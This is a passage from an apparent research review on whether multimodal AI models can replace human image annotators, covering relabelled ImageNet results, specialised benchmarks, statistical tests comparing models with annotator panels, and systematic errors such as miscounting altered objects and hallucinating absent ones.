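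Much of this difference comes from the labelling rule. The team first asked annotators to label every object they could find, then dropped that rule because the results depended on how far each person zoomed in. The final rule covers only objects that stand out at first sight. The new labels are better than the old ones, but they still depend on a codebook that its writers revised as they went along.

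Newer test sets that borrow ImageNet's classes have inherited some of its problems. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, the group took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree and counted how often the shared answer contradicts the dataset's label. On six derived test sets this happened for 5% to 15% of the images, which is 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on relabelled ImageNet images. The group treats the excess over the ImageNet rate as a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. That seems too confident for a set like ImageNet-A, whose creators picked photographs that fool classifiers, because two models are more likely to make the same mistake on such images.

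### When annotators saw GPT-4o's answers

Kisel and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could catch their own annotators' mistakes. They sent back the 2,972 photographs whose original label was not among the new ones for a second look. Each photograph came with four suggestions, in random order and without their sources: the original label, the new label or labels, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer.

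For about 1,500 of these photographs, GPT-4o had given a valid answer that contradicted the new labels. The annotators adopted its label or added it to their own in 52.6% of the cases with a single new label and 49.5% of those with several. They kept at least some of their own labels and added nothing from GPT-4o in 30.9% of the single-label cases and 47.5% of the others. In about half of the single-label cases, they decided that the label from the first round was completely wrong.

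This is good evidence that a model can point people to labels worth rechecking, but not that GPT-4o is as accurate as a trained annotator. The researchers selected the 1,500 photographs, about 5% of the collection, because they were hard and GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The second round left out roughly 3,700 photographs for which the original and new labels agreed but GPT-4o gave a different class in the main test. GPT-4o was probably at fault in most of those cases. The annotators also saw the model's suggestions before deciding, which may have swayed them.

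### An earlier verdict and newer models

*Why Are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that multimodal models performed far below CLIP on ImageNet, according to Kisel and colleagues. Another 2024 study concluded that newer models had caught up with systems like CLIP.

The two studies used different answer formats. Zhang and colleagues matched open answers by exact wording. They offered at most 100 classes at a time because older models could not take long prompts. To handle off-list answers, they had the model score every class in turn, which takes 1,000 times as long with 1,000 classes. The more favourable study used multiple choice with up to 26 options.

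The 2024 verdict was too harsh but is still partly right. With a better format and better labels, GPT-4o beats the 77.0% that the original CLIP scored on ImageNet's uncorrected labels, though this is only a rough comparison. It still scores below SigLIP 2, which anyone can download and run far more cheaply. On this evidence, a dual-encoder model is still the better choice for sorting photographs into everyday classes with clear names.

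The results for newer models point the same way, although they cover only open answers. On the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid class, Volkov and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

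GPT-4o had also scored 77.6% with open answers on the new labels. The matching scores don't establish that GPT-5.4 is no better, because GPT-4o's test left out most wild animals and open answers were its weaker format. These figures also don't show how GPT-5.4, or the GPT-6 models that followed it, would do with the full list.

The study also shows that much of the apparent error comes from asking for one label. On photographs with several classes, GPT-5.4's answer matched some object in the picture 77% of the time, but the largest object only 51% of the time. Researchers who want a particular object labeled should specify which one in the prompt, or ask for every class present.

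### Specialised classes

Many annotation projects need classes that are less familiar than ImageNet's. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because it also measures how well people agree. It has photographs of used data-centre hardware and 24 classes, such as hard drives, network cards and power supplies, plus "none" for everything else. Eight graduate students in electrical and computer engineering labelled the test set of nearly 10,000 images. When two of them labelled the same image, they chose the same class 74.0% of the time (kappa 0.72). When a student saw an image again about 200 tasks later, the two answers matched 84.0% of the time.

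| | All images | Images with one of the 24 classes | Images marked "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against another | 74.0% | 76.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.8% | 70.6% | 19.2% |
| CLIP (better of two versions) | 46.6% | 56.8% | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5 matched the human label on 66% of images, compared with 74% for a second person. When the image showed one of the 24 classes, Qwen3.5 matched about as often as the second person did. Nearly all of the gap came from images labelled "none", because Qwen3.5 usually assigned unfamiliar hardware to one of the 24 classes. People also often disagreed about "none", but far less often than the models did.

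Overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of images that fit no class, which was 21% in this test. If that share were 50%, the same error rates would give Qwen3.5 an accuracy of 50% and a second annotator about 70%. Adding "none" to the list does not make a model use it, so anyone sorting a mixed collection should test the model on images that belong to no class.

Qwen3.5's score may also be too high. It had helped to produce the three class suggestions that the students saw with each image. Gemma 3 played no part in building the dataset, so its result is cleaner. On the 782 images where two different students agreed, Gemma 3 scored 73.3% and Qwen3.5 80.4%, which means that ambiguous images explain only some of the errors. (Classes are also the easier part of this codebook. On whether a part was damaged, the students' alpha was just 0.08.)

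Both multimodal models beat CLIP by a wide margin on this benchmark, although SigLIP 2 beat them on ImageNet. One likely reason is that the multimodal models received written definitions of the classes. However, CLIP dates from 2021, and the benchmark has no result for SigLIP 2.

Accuracy on satellite images can fall quickly as the list of classes grows. *GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) used one model to describe each image in words and a language model to choose a class from the description. If the choice was not on the list, CLIP picked a class from the image instead. The best combinations of models reached 93.2% accuracy on whether an image contains buildings, 71.4% on 21 types of land use and 56.5% on 45 types of scene. CLIP alone scored 58.8%, 71.0% and 61.0% on the same tasks, so the descriptions helped a great deal with identifying buildings but did not help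 with the longest list. RS-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on satellite images, had scored 95.9% and 85.8% on the two longer lists.

Telling the model that describes the images which classes to expect often lowered accuracy. When Kosmos-2 wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o chose among the 21 land uses, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 51.7% if Kosmos-2's prompt included the class list. Hacheme and colleagues also tried sorting images into five broad groups before choosing a class within the group. The best set-up found the right group for 86.4% of images but the right class for only 66.2%, which was below the best result without groups. These models were small or old even in 2025, so the drop in accuracy from two classes to 45 is more informative than the scores themselves.

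Animal species are harder still for small models. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on choosing among 96 species. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a camera in the field. The best, Qwen3-VL 8B, correctly identified 56.5% of clean photographs and 34.2% of camera-trap images, which are often blurred or dark. BioCLIP, a specialist model with only 300 million parameters, scored 89.7% on the clean photographs and 71.0% on cropped camera-trap images.

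The general models identified the correct order, a broad group such as the carnivores, in 77 to 80% of images, and the exact species in 37 to 44%. A project that needs only broad groups could therefore use them with far fewer errors than one that needs species.

Answer format mattered here too. On camera-trap pictures, the smallest Qwen3-VL failed to answer 49% of the questions even when given the full list. Without a list, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the models' answers were scientific names of species that do not exist. These invented names are easy to catch with a taxonomic database, unlike wrong answers that name a real species.

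Neither Hacheme and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how often two people would agree on their images, so we can't tell how close these scores are to the level of human agreement. Kisel and colleagues did have an expert's labels for four members of the weasel family. ImageNet's original labels matched the expert's on only 70.4% of 159 photographs. GPT-4o, choosing from all 1,000 classes, matched on 84.3%, so it was more accurate here than the human labels researchers had used to score it. SigLIP 2 matched on 91.8%.

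GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely by species. It recognised every weasel and domestic ferret and 95% of the minks, but only 5 of the 28 polecats.

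## Human disagreement and the case for replacing an annotator

Careful people disagree about whether a face is attractive, or whether a person in a short clip looks sad or merely tired. An expert cannot settle these questions the way they could settle whether an animal is a polecat, so there is no single set of correct labels against which to score a model.

The best available standard for judging a model's labels is how well people agree with each other. Suppose two people label the same photographs as attractive or not, and they agree on 75% of them. A model that also agrees with the first person on 75% does as well as the second person. Agreement of 60% would be worse than the second person's, and 95% would be odd, because the model would be predicting the first person's taste far better than another human can.

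Human agreement can also be a misleading standard for judging a model. People disagree when a question is open to interpretation, but also when they are tired, careless or badly instructed. When agreement is low for the latter reasons, a model looks good by comparison even though its labels are no better. This standard is fair only if the annotators were suited to the task, and some studies don't measure human agreement at all.

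### Attractive faces and pale skin

CelebA is a public dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "attractive". In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT, an open-weight model, one question per attribute about each of 1,000 photographs. The model's 40,000 answers matched the original human labels 79.5% of the time. Agreement averaged 92% for the attributes that Lu and Zhong classed as objective, 74% for a middle group and 67% for the subjective ones.

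Two reviewers then relabelled the cases where the model's label differed from the original. The final label was the majority of the original label, the model's label and the new label.

| Attribute | Model matched original label | Disputes decided for the model | Disputes decided for the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.0% | 2 | 28 |
| Blond hair | 87.0% | 116 | 14 |
| Attractive | 59.1% | 111 | 298 |
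| Oval face | 53.1% | 183 | 286 |
| Pale skin | 22.6% | 406 | 368 |

The model matched 89.1% of the final labels, but most of this rise comes from the voting rule. Labels on which the model and the original annotators agreed counted as correct without review. Reviewers decided the 8,193 disputed labels and sided with the model on 3,839 of them, or 47%. If they had chosen between the two at random, the model would have matched about 89.8% of the final labels. The original human labels matched 90.4%.

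The reviewers rejected nearly half of the disputed human labels, so the original labels were an unreliable standard. For "pale skin", the model matched the original labels on only 22.6% of photographs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The model and the original annotators must have drawn the line between pale and not pale in very different places, and the reviewers sided with each almost equally often.

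Lu and Zhong do not report how often two people agree on these attributes, so readers cannot judge whether 67% on the subjective ones is good or bad. They suggest only that a model could replace one or more annotators in projects that already collect several labels per item.

### Emotions in short clips

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Facial Emotion Annotation with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Fu, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, on 2,339 clips of everyday life. Each clip lasts one or two seconds and has a human label for one of seven emotions. Zhang and Fu took five frames from each clip. When the model labelled each frame separately, 38% of its labels were correct. When it gave one label to all five frames joined into a single image, 46% were correct. This was also more accurate than a majority vote over the separate frames. With the emotions merged into negative,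 neutral and positive, the best accuracy was 65%.

Zhang and Fu compare these results with random guessing, which would score 14% on seven classes and 33% on three. Always choosing the most common label would be a harder baseline, scoring 27% on seven classes and 56% on three. The model's best three-class result is therefore only 9 points better than labeling every clip negative.

The model also labelled too many clips as sad. With the joined frames, it found 71% of the sad clips, but only 39% of the clips it labelled sad had that reference label. These figures imply that it labelled about 900 clips as sad, compared with 501 in the human labels. It did much better on happy clips, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 62%, but found only about 3 of the 31 clips labelled as disgust.

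For comparison, 16 older models trained on this dataset scored between 27% and 47% on the same clips. Those models may have been weak, a second of video may show too little of an emotion, or the labels may be noisy. Measuring human agreement would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and Fu don't report it.

### Objects that slip into a picture

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, did measure human agreement. They studied text-to-image systems, which often draw things that a prompt mentions without asking for them. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", a system might produce any of these:

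- a coach with a tiger's head, which ruins the scene ("disruptive")
- a tiger on the team's emblem, which the scene can absorb ("silent")
- a poster with a tiger looming behind the coach as a clear metaphor ("integrated")
- a fierce-looking coach and no tiger ("withheld")

The first two count as over-realization, meaning that the object appears in a way the prompt does not call for.

Two people labelled each of 2,841 images, and they chose incompatible labels for 588. For example, one prompt describes a woman at breakfast who wonders what her absent cat is doing, and the system put a framed photo of a cat on the counter. One annotator reasonably thought this was a sensible way to include an animal that lives elsewhere, and the other, also reasonably, thought the picture should contain no cat.

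Huang and colleagues needed labels for far more images than people could check, so they used Claude Opus 5. When they asked it to choose one of the four labels, its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels (kappa) was only 0.46. They then replaced the single question with a short series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the object appears in the image. After seeing its mistakes on half of the human-labelled images, the model proposed better wordings, which raised kappa on that half from 0.61 to 0.68. This involved more preparation than zero-shot labelling, although the model's weights stayed the same.

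The table gives kappa on the other half, beside kappa between the two people.

| Decision | Model and human labels | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object appear? | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Over-realized or correct? | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Which of the four labels? | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Four labels, object in someone's thoughts | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Four labels, object hidden from view | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. The comparison favors the model because its score covers only images with an agreed human label, which leaves out the most ambiguous cases, while the score for human agreement includes images on which the two people disagreed. Even so, the model scored lower. A fair comparison would need a third person to label the same images as the model.

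The overall figures also don't show a large gap on prompts where an object should be hidden from view, such as the text of a letter that someone is reading. People agreed well with each other on these prompts, but the model did not agree well with them.

In a further check, one researcher relabelled 202 images made from real users' prompts, without seeing the model's labels. Kappa between the researcher and the model was 0.70 on the four labels, as high as between the two people in the main study. The model still labelled over-realization too often. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rates of over-realization by 2 to 12 points, with the largest drop, from 80% to 68%, for hidden objects.

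### Seventy-seven questions about a TikTok video

Paekivi and Karjus (2026), in *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 77 questions about each of about 9,650 videos from Estonian brands and organisations. Some questions, such as the camera angle, concern things anyone can see or hear. Others, such as which element of a drama dominates the video, come from theories of narrative and signs.

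Three paid students were to label 100 videos, but they completed only 40, 73 and 58 of them. Fifty-seven videos had labels from at least two students, which gave 1,133 comparisons between the model's label and a human majority. There were only about 15 comparisons per question, so results for single questions are rough.

| Group of questions | Alpha between people | Raw agreement between people | Model's accuracy | Model's macro-F1 |
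|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.58 | 81% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Presenter | 0.45 | 73% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Dominant dramatic element (Burke) | 0.07 | 57% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Use of signs and symbols (Chandler) | −0.09 | 64% | 54% | 0.24 |

In the third row, the model's accuracy equals the raw agreement between people. This is little evidence that the model labels drama at a human level, because an alpha of 0.07 means that the students barely agreed more often than chance would predict. Paekivi and Karjus point out that the students had no special training and received only a general description and the text of the questions. Better-prepared annotators might have agreed more, or the concepts might be too vague for short videos.

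The model's errors were also more one-sided than ordinary human disagreement. In 86% of its disagreements with people about a video's core conflict, the model named a conflict, such as a quest, where people saw no overt one. It also labeled content as symbolic where people saw plain depiction, and described the relationship between presenter and viewer as more intimate than people did.

### The argument for replacement

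Researchers who want to use a model in place of a person often rely on an argument like this:

1. The model agrees with a panel of annotators as well as a member of the panel does.
2. The panel's purpose is to produce labels on which its members agree.
3. Therefore, the model can take a member's place.

The first premise is an empirical claim about one model and one task. Testing it requires a direct comparison of the model and human annotators on the same items, which the studies above lack. Two recent statistical tests provide one.

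### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a six-step test that compares the model with each human annotator in turn.

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna. On each item, Anna's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as Anna, and the model's score is the share who chose the same label as the model.
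3. The researcher counts how often the model's score is at least as high as Anna's, and how often Anna's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for multiple tests, since several tests give several chances of a lucky win. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at or below 5%, even though the tests overlap.
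6. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

If m people label every item, the model's score on item x<sub>i</sub> with person j set aside is

$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

where f is the model's label and h<sub>k</sub> is the label from person k. The model beats person j if the data support

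$$\rho_j^{f} > \rho_j^{h} - \varepsilon$$

where the two ρ's are the shares from step 3, for the model and for the person.

Suppose three people, including Anna, label 100 images. Anna and the model tie on 70, the model does better on 12, and Anna does better on 18. The model therefore does at least as well as Anna on 82% of the images, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 88%, a gap of 6 points. The p-value is about 0.05 with an allowance of 0.15 and about 0.006 with an allowance of 0.20. The corrected threshold for declaring three wins is about 0.027. If the numbers are the same for the other two people, the model beats all three with an allowance of 0.20 but none of them with 0.15.

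The researcher chooses the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers, since experts cost the most, so a model can fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still pass. The four models they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05. Whether a model passes therefore depends partly on how much agreement the researcher will give up to save money.

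Two of their ten datasets contain images, and they tested four commercial models from 2024 on both. In the first, students had rated five features of skin lesions, such as asymmetry and the number of colours. For numerical ratings like these, the test measures how far a rating is from the other people's ratings instead of counting exact matches. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students, GPT-4o-mini beat four, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat one, and GPT-4o beat none. All four models passed on the colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a single verdict for a whole codebook can hide a question on which the model fails.

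In the second image dataset, crowd workers had described tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, in their own words. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed, and it would have failed with two of the four programs that the researchers tried for measuring how similar two descriptions were.

The standard test can also pass a useless model when one answer is very common. In one of the text datasets, people gave the top rating 89% of the time, and a model that always gave that rating would have passed through ties alone. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to items with rare labels, which anyone testing labels for a rare event in video would need.

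### A test for changing panels

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Crowdsourcing projects often can't meet this requirement because each worker labels only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, requires only that each item have at least three human labels, which can come from any annotators.

The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. For each item it draws three human labels, then makes a second panel by replacing one of them with the model's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels, R<sub>h</sub>, and for the mixed panels, R<sub>m</sub>. After a few hundred repetitions, the model passes if at least 95% of the draws satisfy, in essence,

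$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

The last term, the allowance, is 10% of the human disagreement, so the test is stricter when people agree more. If the human alpha is 0.51, the mixed panel may lose about 0.05. If the human alpha is 0.87, it may lose only 0.013.

Omar and colleagues ran simulations with known correct answers. With 200 items, models better than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and worse models passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the better models passed 88% of the time.

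They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, 95 passed. The table gives the alphas for images and video when the models reasoned first.

| Dataset | People only | One label from a commercial model | One label from a small open-weight model |
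|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs, ten classes) | 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.82 |
| Flickr8k-Expert (image descriptions) | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| T2I-DPO (generated images) | 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Vibe-Arena (generated images) | 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| T2V-Preference (generated videos) | 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

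The facial expression results show why it is useful to compare models with human agreement. An alpha of 0.54 is slightly higher than people reached among themselves, though it is poor by the usual thresholds for content analysis. On this dataset, the best commercial models of 2026 fit into a human panel about as well as another person, while the small open-weight models clearly lowered the panel's agreement. No model passed on Flickr8k-Expert, because people agreed so well that even a small drop in agreement was enough to fail.

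CIFAR-10H also has separate reference labels, which can be used to check the test itself. An average person was right on 94% of the images. Omar and colleagues found nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, although it is a single dataset with an unusually clear question.

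The only video dataset, in the last row, offers almost no evidence about video annotation. People hardly agreed on the generated videos, so there was little agreement for a model to preserve. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2.

The results of both tests also depend on which annotators are on the panel. A researcher could choose careless annotators so that the model beats them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to report human agreement, describe the annotators and publish their labels. Readers can then recognize a weak panel, but they can't tell how the model would have done against a better one.

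### Agreement with several possible meanings

The tests don't address the second premise, that the panel's purpose was agreement. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a mismatch can have several meanings, which counts against this premise because an agreement score treats every mismatch alike.

Matching labels are just as ambiguous, because annotators can choose the same label for different reasons. Two people might both call a face attractive, one because of its features and the other because of a friendly expression. A model might give the same label because the photograph has professional lighting. The three labels agree, but they would mislead a researcher who wants to know which features people find attractive.

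For projects that need only the label, how the annotator reached it matters only when the material changes. A picture editor who wants to find smiling faces does not care how the annotator recognised them, and researchers rarely check human annotators' reasons either. But if a model relied on lighting and the next collection consists of amateur snapshots, its labels will start to differ from people's, while people who judged facial features will probably carry on as before. A pass therefore applies only to the kind of material in the test sample, and Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain.

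A second objection is that disagreement can be worth keeping. An annotator may be the only one to notice that a meme insults a minority because they belong to that minority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority label. Such a model would match or beat every person on every item, but it would discard every dissenting label.

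Omar and colleagues respond that their main test suits projects that need one label per item, such as most training sets and benchmarks. For projects that study different perspectives, they suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators. They tried this on text data in which people from 13 overlapping demographic groups judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

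A stricter variant of the test is also available for projects without information about groups. A model fails if it raises the panel's agreement too much, because the panel has then lost some of its variety. This variant checks how much disagreement remains but not the reasons for it, so a model could pass by disagreeing as often as a person does, for quite different reasons.

### From one annotator to the whole panel

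Even if both premises are true, they support replacing only one member of a panel. Replacing all the members is a much bigger change, though it accounts for most of the savings.

Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions that have clear answers, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. Replacing the whole panel with a model as accurate as one of these people would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%. Asking the model three times would help little, because it usually repeats its answer. Real people share some errors too, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a panel can still outvote one member's mistake.

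Some models may be better annotators than a typical panel member, since the mixed panel agreed more closely than the all-human panel in 49 of the 71 passing cases with reasoning. However, neither test compares the model with the majority vote of a full panel.

How much this objection matters depends on what the model would replace. Outside the reliability tests, a single coder labelled each of the German-language TikTok news videos described earlier, so a model that does as well as one person would be a fair substitute there. Where three people vote on each item, the same result justifies giving the model one of the three votes, much as Lu and Zhong suggested. To test whether the model could replace all three, a researcher could compare it with the panel's majority vote, using labels from a separate group of people as the standard for both.

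## Image errors that follow from expectation and weak perception

Replacing a whole panel of human annotators with one model is riskiest when the model repeats its mistakes. A tired person may miscount the objects in one photograph and get the next one right, so many of these slips cancel out over thousands of photographs. A model's systematic error recurs on similar items, such as every photograph of a chair with a missing leg, and labelling more photographs doesn't reduce it.

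Many systematic errors on images occur because the model either answers from what such scenes usually contain (for example, that a three-legged chair has four legs) or fails to pick up a visible detail, such as which of two boxes is on the left. The wrong answers help to tell these causes apart. On three-legged chairs, nearly all the errors will be "four" if expectation is the cause, but they will be spread over "two", "four" and "five" if the model counts badly.

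### Familiar things with one part changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tests the effect of expectation with 464 pictures, each at three sizes. In most of them, the researchers changed one element of something familiar, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, first answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers fit the familiar version instead. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

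Expectation can also come from the picture itself. Some pictures were grids of dice-like cells that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models could not have learned these grids in training, yet average accuracy on the odd cell was only 22%, and over half of the wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a larger and cleaner test on newer models. They generated 554 pairs of realistic images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. Each question offered four numbers, including the usual one and the altered one. The 16 models answered without written reasoning. GPT-5 did even worse on counting in a similar test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026).

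| Test | Who answered | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Five models from 2025, average | 100% | 17.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People, majority of 25 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

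The three tests use different pictures, so the higher scores in the third don't show that models have improved. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, but two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%), beat it on altered ones. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model counts, because it can answer correctly by giving the usual number.

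Across the 16 models, 39.1% of answers on altered images gave the usual number and only 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so expectation explains most of the errors. Models gave the usual number most often when a part had been removed, for 64 to 67% of images, compared with 22 to 36% when a part had been added.

The human scores somewhat overstate how well individuals do, since a majority vote among 25 people can cancel out several careless answers. In the 2025 study, people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. But a 48-point gap is too large to be due to voting alone.

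A more serious objection is that five-legged pumas don't occur in real collections, so these scores don't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary photographs, where the expected answer is usually true. They do predict that its errors will fall on the photographs where the expected answer is false. The test images are also hard to make. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 generated counting images passed a check for ambiguity.

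Simple remedies help only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and asked them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the counted parts also added 4.3 points, and written reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation must come mainly from recognising the subject in the image.

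Damage inspection is clearly at risk because the task is to find exceptions. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographed chairs lack a leg, and a model reports four legs for 65% of them. It will find only 70 of the broken chairs, but its overall accuracy will still be 98.7% if it makes no other mistakes.

### Objects that the scene suggests

Expectation can also lead a model to report objects that aren't there, such as a fork in a photograph of a laid table, an error called object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test for it, POPE, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people marked 80 kinds of everyday object, and asked six questions about each, three about objects that were present and three about objects that were absent, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?"

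POPE comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- at random
- from the most frequent objects in the whole dataset ("popular")
- from the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph ("adversarial")

Some 2023 models did badly even on the random version. LLaVA, an early open-weight model, answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and was right on 54%, barely better than chance.

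Later models did not say "yes" to everything, but context still misled them. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports results for 17 open-weight models. InternVL2.5-26B wrongly reported 4% of the randomly chosen absent objects and 24% of the adversarial ones, which often appear alongside objects that are in the image. The rates for the smaller Ovis2-8B were 1.5% and 8.8%.

Some of those errors were in the reference labels. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Among the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on average F1.

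*SpecLook* (2026) provides a more recent check. It describes a system that decides whether a question needs a closer look at the image. Of the POPE questions that the system answered after a single look, it got 234 wrong by the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, which left 56 clear mistakes and put the accuracy of single-look answers at 98.0%. These were probably the easier questions, but recent models now make few errors about everyday objects in COCO photographs.

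When asked whether an object is present, models err more often on photographs from OpenImages and Objects365 than on those from COCO. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, built harder tests from these three datasets. For each kind of object, they found the five others that most often appear with it. They counted a question as misleading if the object was absent but at least two of these companions were present, and 80% of the questions in each test were misleading. The average error of 21 open-weight models was 7.8% on COCO, 28.7% on OpenImages and 26.4% on Objects365. Even the best model for each dataset was wrong on about 18% of the OpenImages and Objects365 questions, compared with about 4% on COCO.

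One likely reason is that model developers have trained heavily on COCO. Labels on the other two datasets may also contain more mistakes, which would inflate the error rates. For a related benchmark, Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5 check the items where nearly all the models contradicted the label, then dropped 835 of those items.

They also tested whether context causes the errors. They erased an object from a photograph with an image editor, left the accompanying objects in place, and asked each model whether the erased object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Models with a larger difference between the two error rates also hallucinated more on unedited photographs (rank correlation 0.78 over 18 models). The correlation held after accounting for how readily each model says "yes".

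A general leaderboard is little help in choosing a model for such questions. Across the 18 models, the ranking on random objects was nearly unrelated to the ranking on objects that the scene suggests (correlation −0.15). Larger commercial models are not necessarily more reliable either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5's accuracy on questions about whether something exists fell from 97.1% on original images to 57.7% on altered ones, where Qwen3-VL 32B scored 74.4%.

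Written words can mislead models in the same way. Mohammad and Younis found that a handwritten sticker naming an absent object can make a model report that object, though models differ widely in how susceptible they are. A test set for labeling advertisements or product photographs by what they show should therefore include pictures with misleading text.

A model that lists the contents of rooms from estate agents' photographs would tend to include an oven in a kitchen that has none, because most kitchens have one. Buyers would want to know that the oven is missing.

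### Answers that survive a blurred image

Altered images show that a model can ignore what is in front of it, but not how often it does so on ordinary test questions. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tries to measure this. For each question, a detector finds the part of the image that the question is about, and a program blurs it. The model answers with the original image x and with the blurred image x<sub>σ</sub>, where σ is the strength of the blur. Zhang then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token:

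$$\text{VSI}(x,q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x,q)\ \|\ f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

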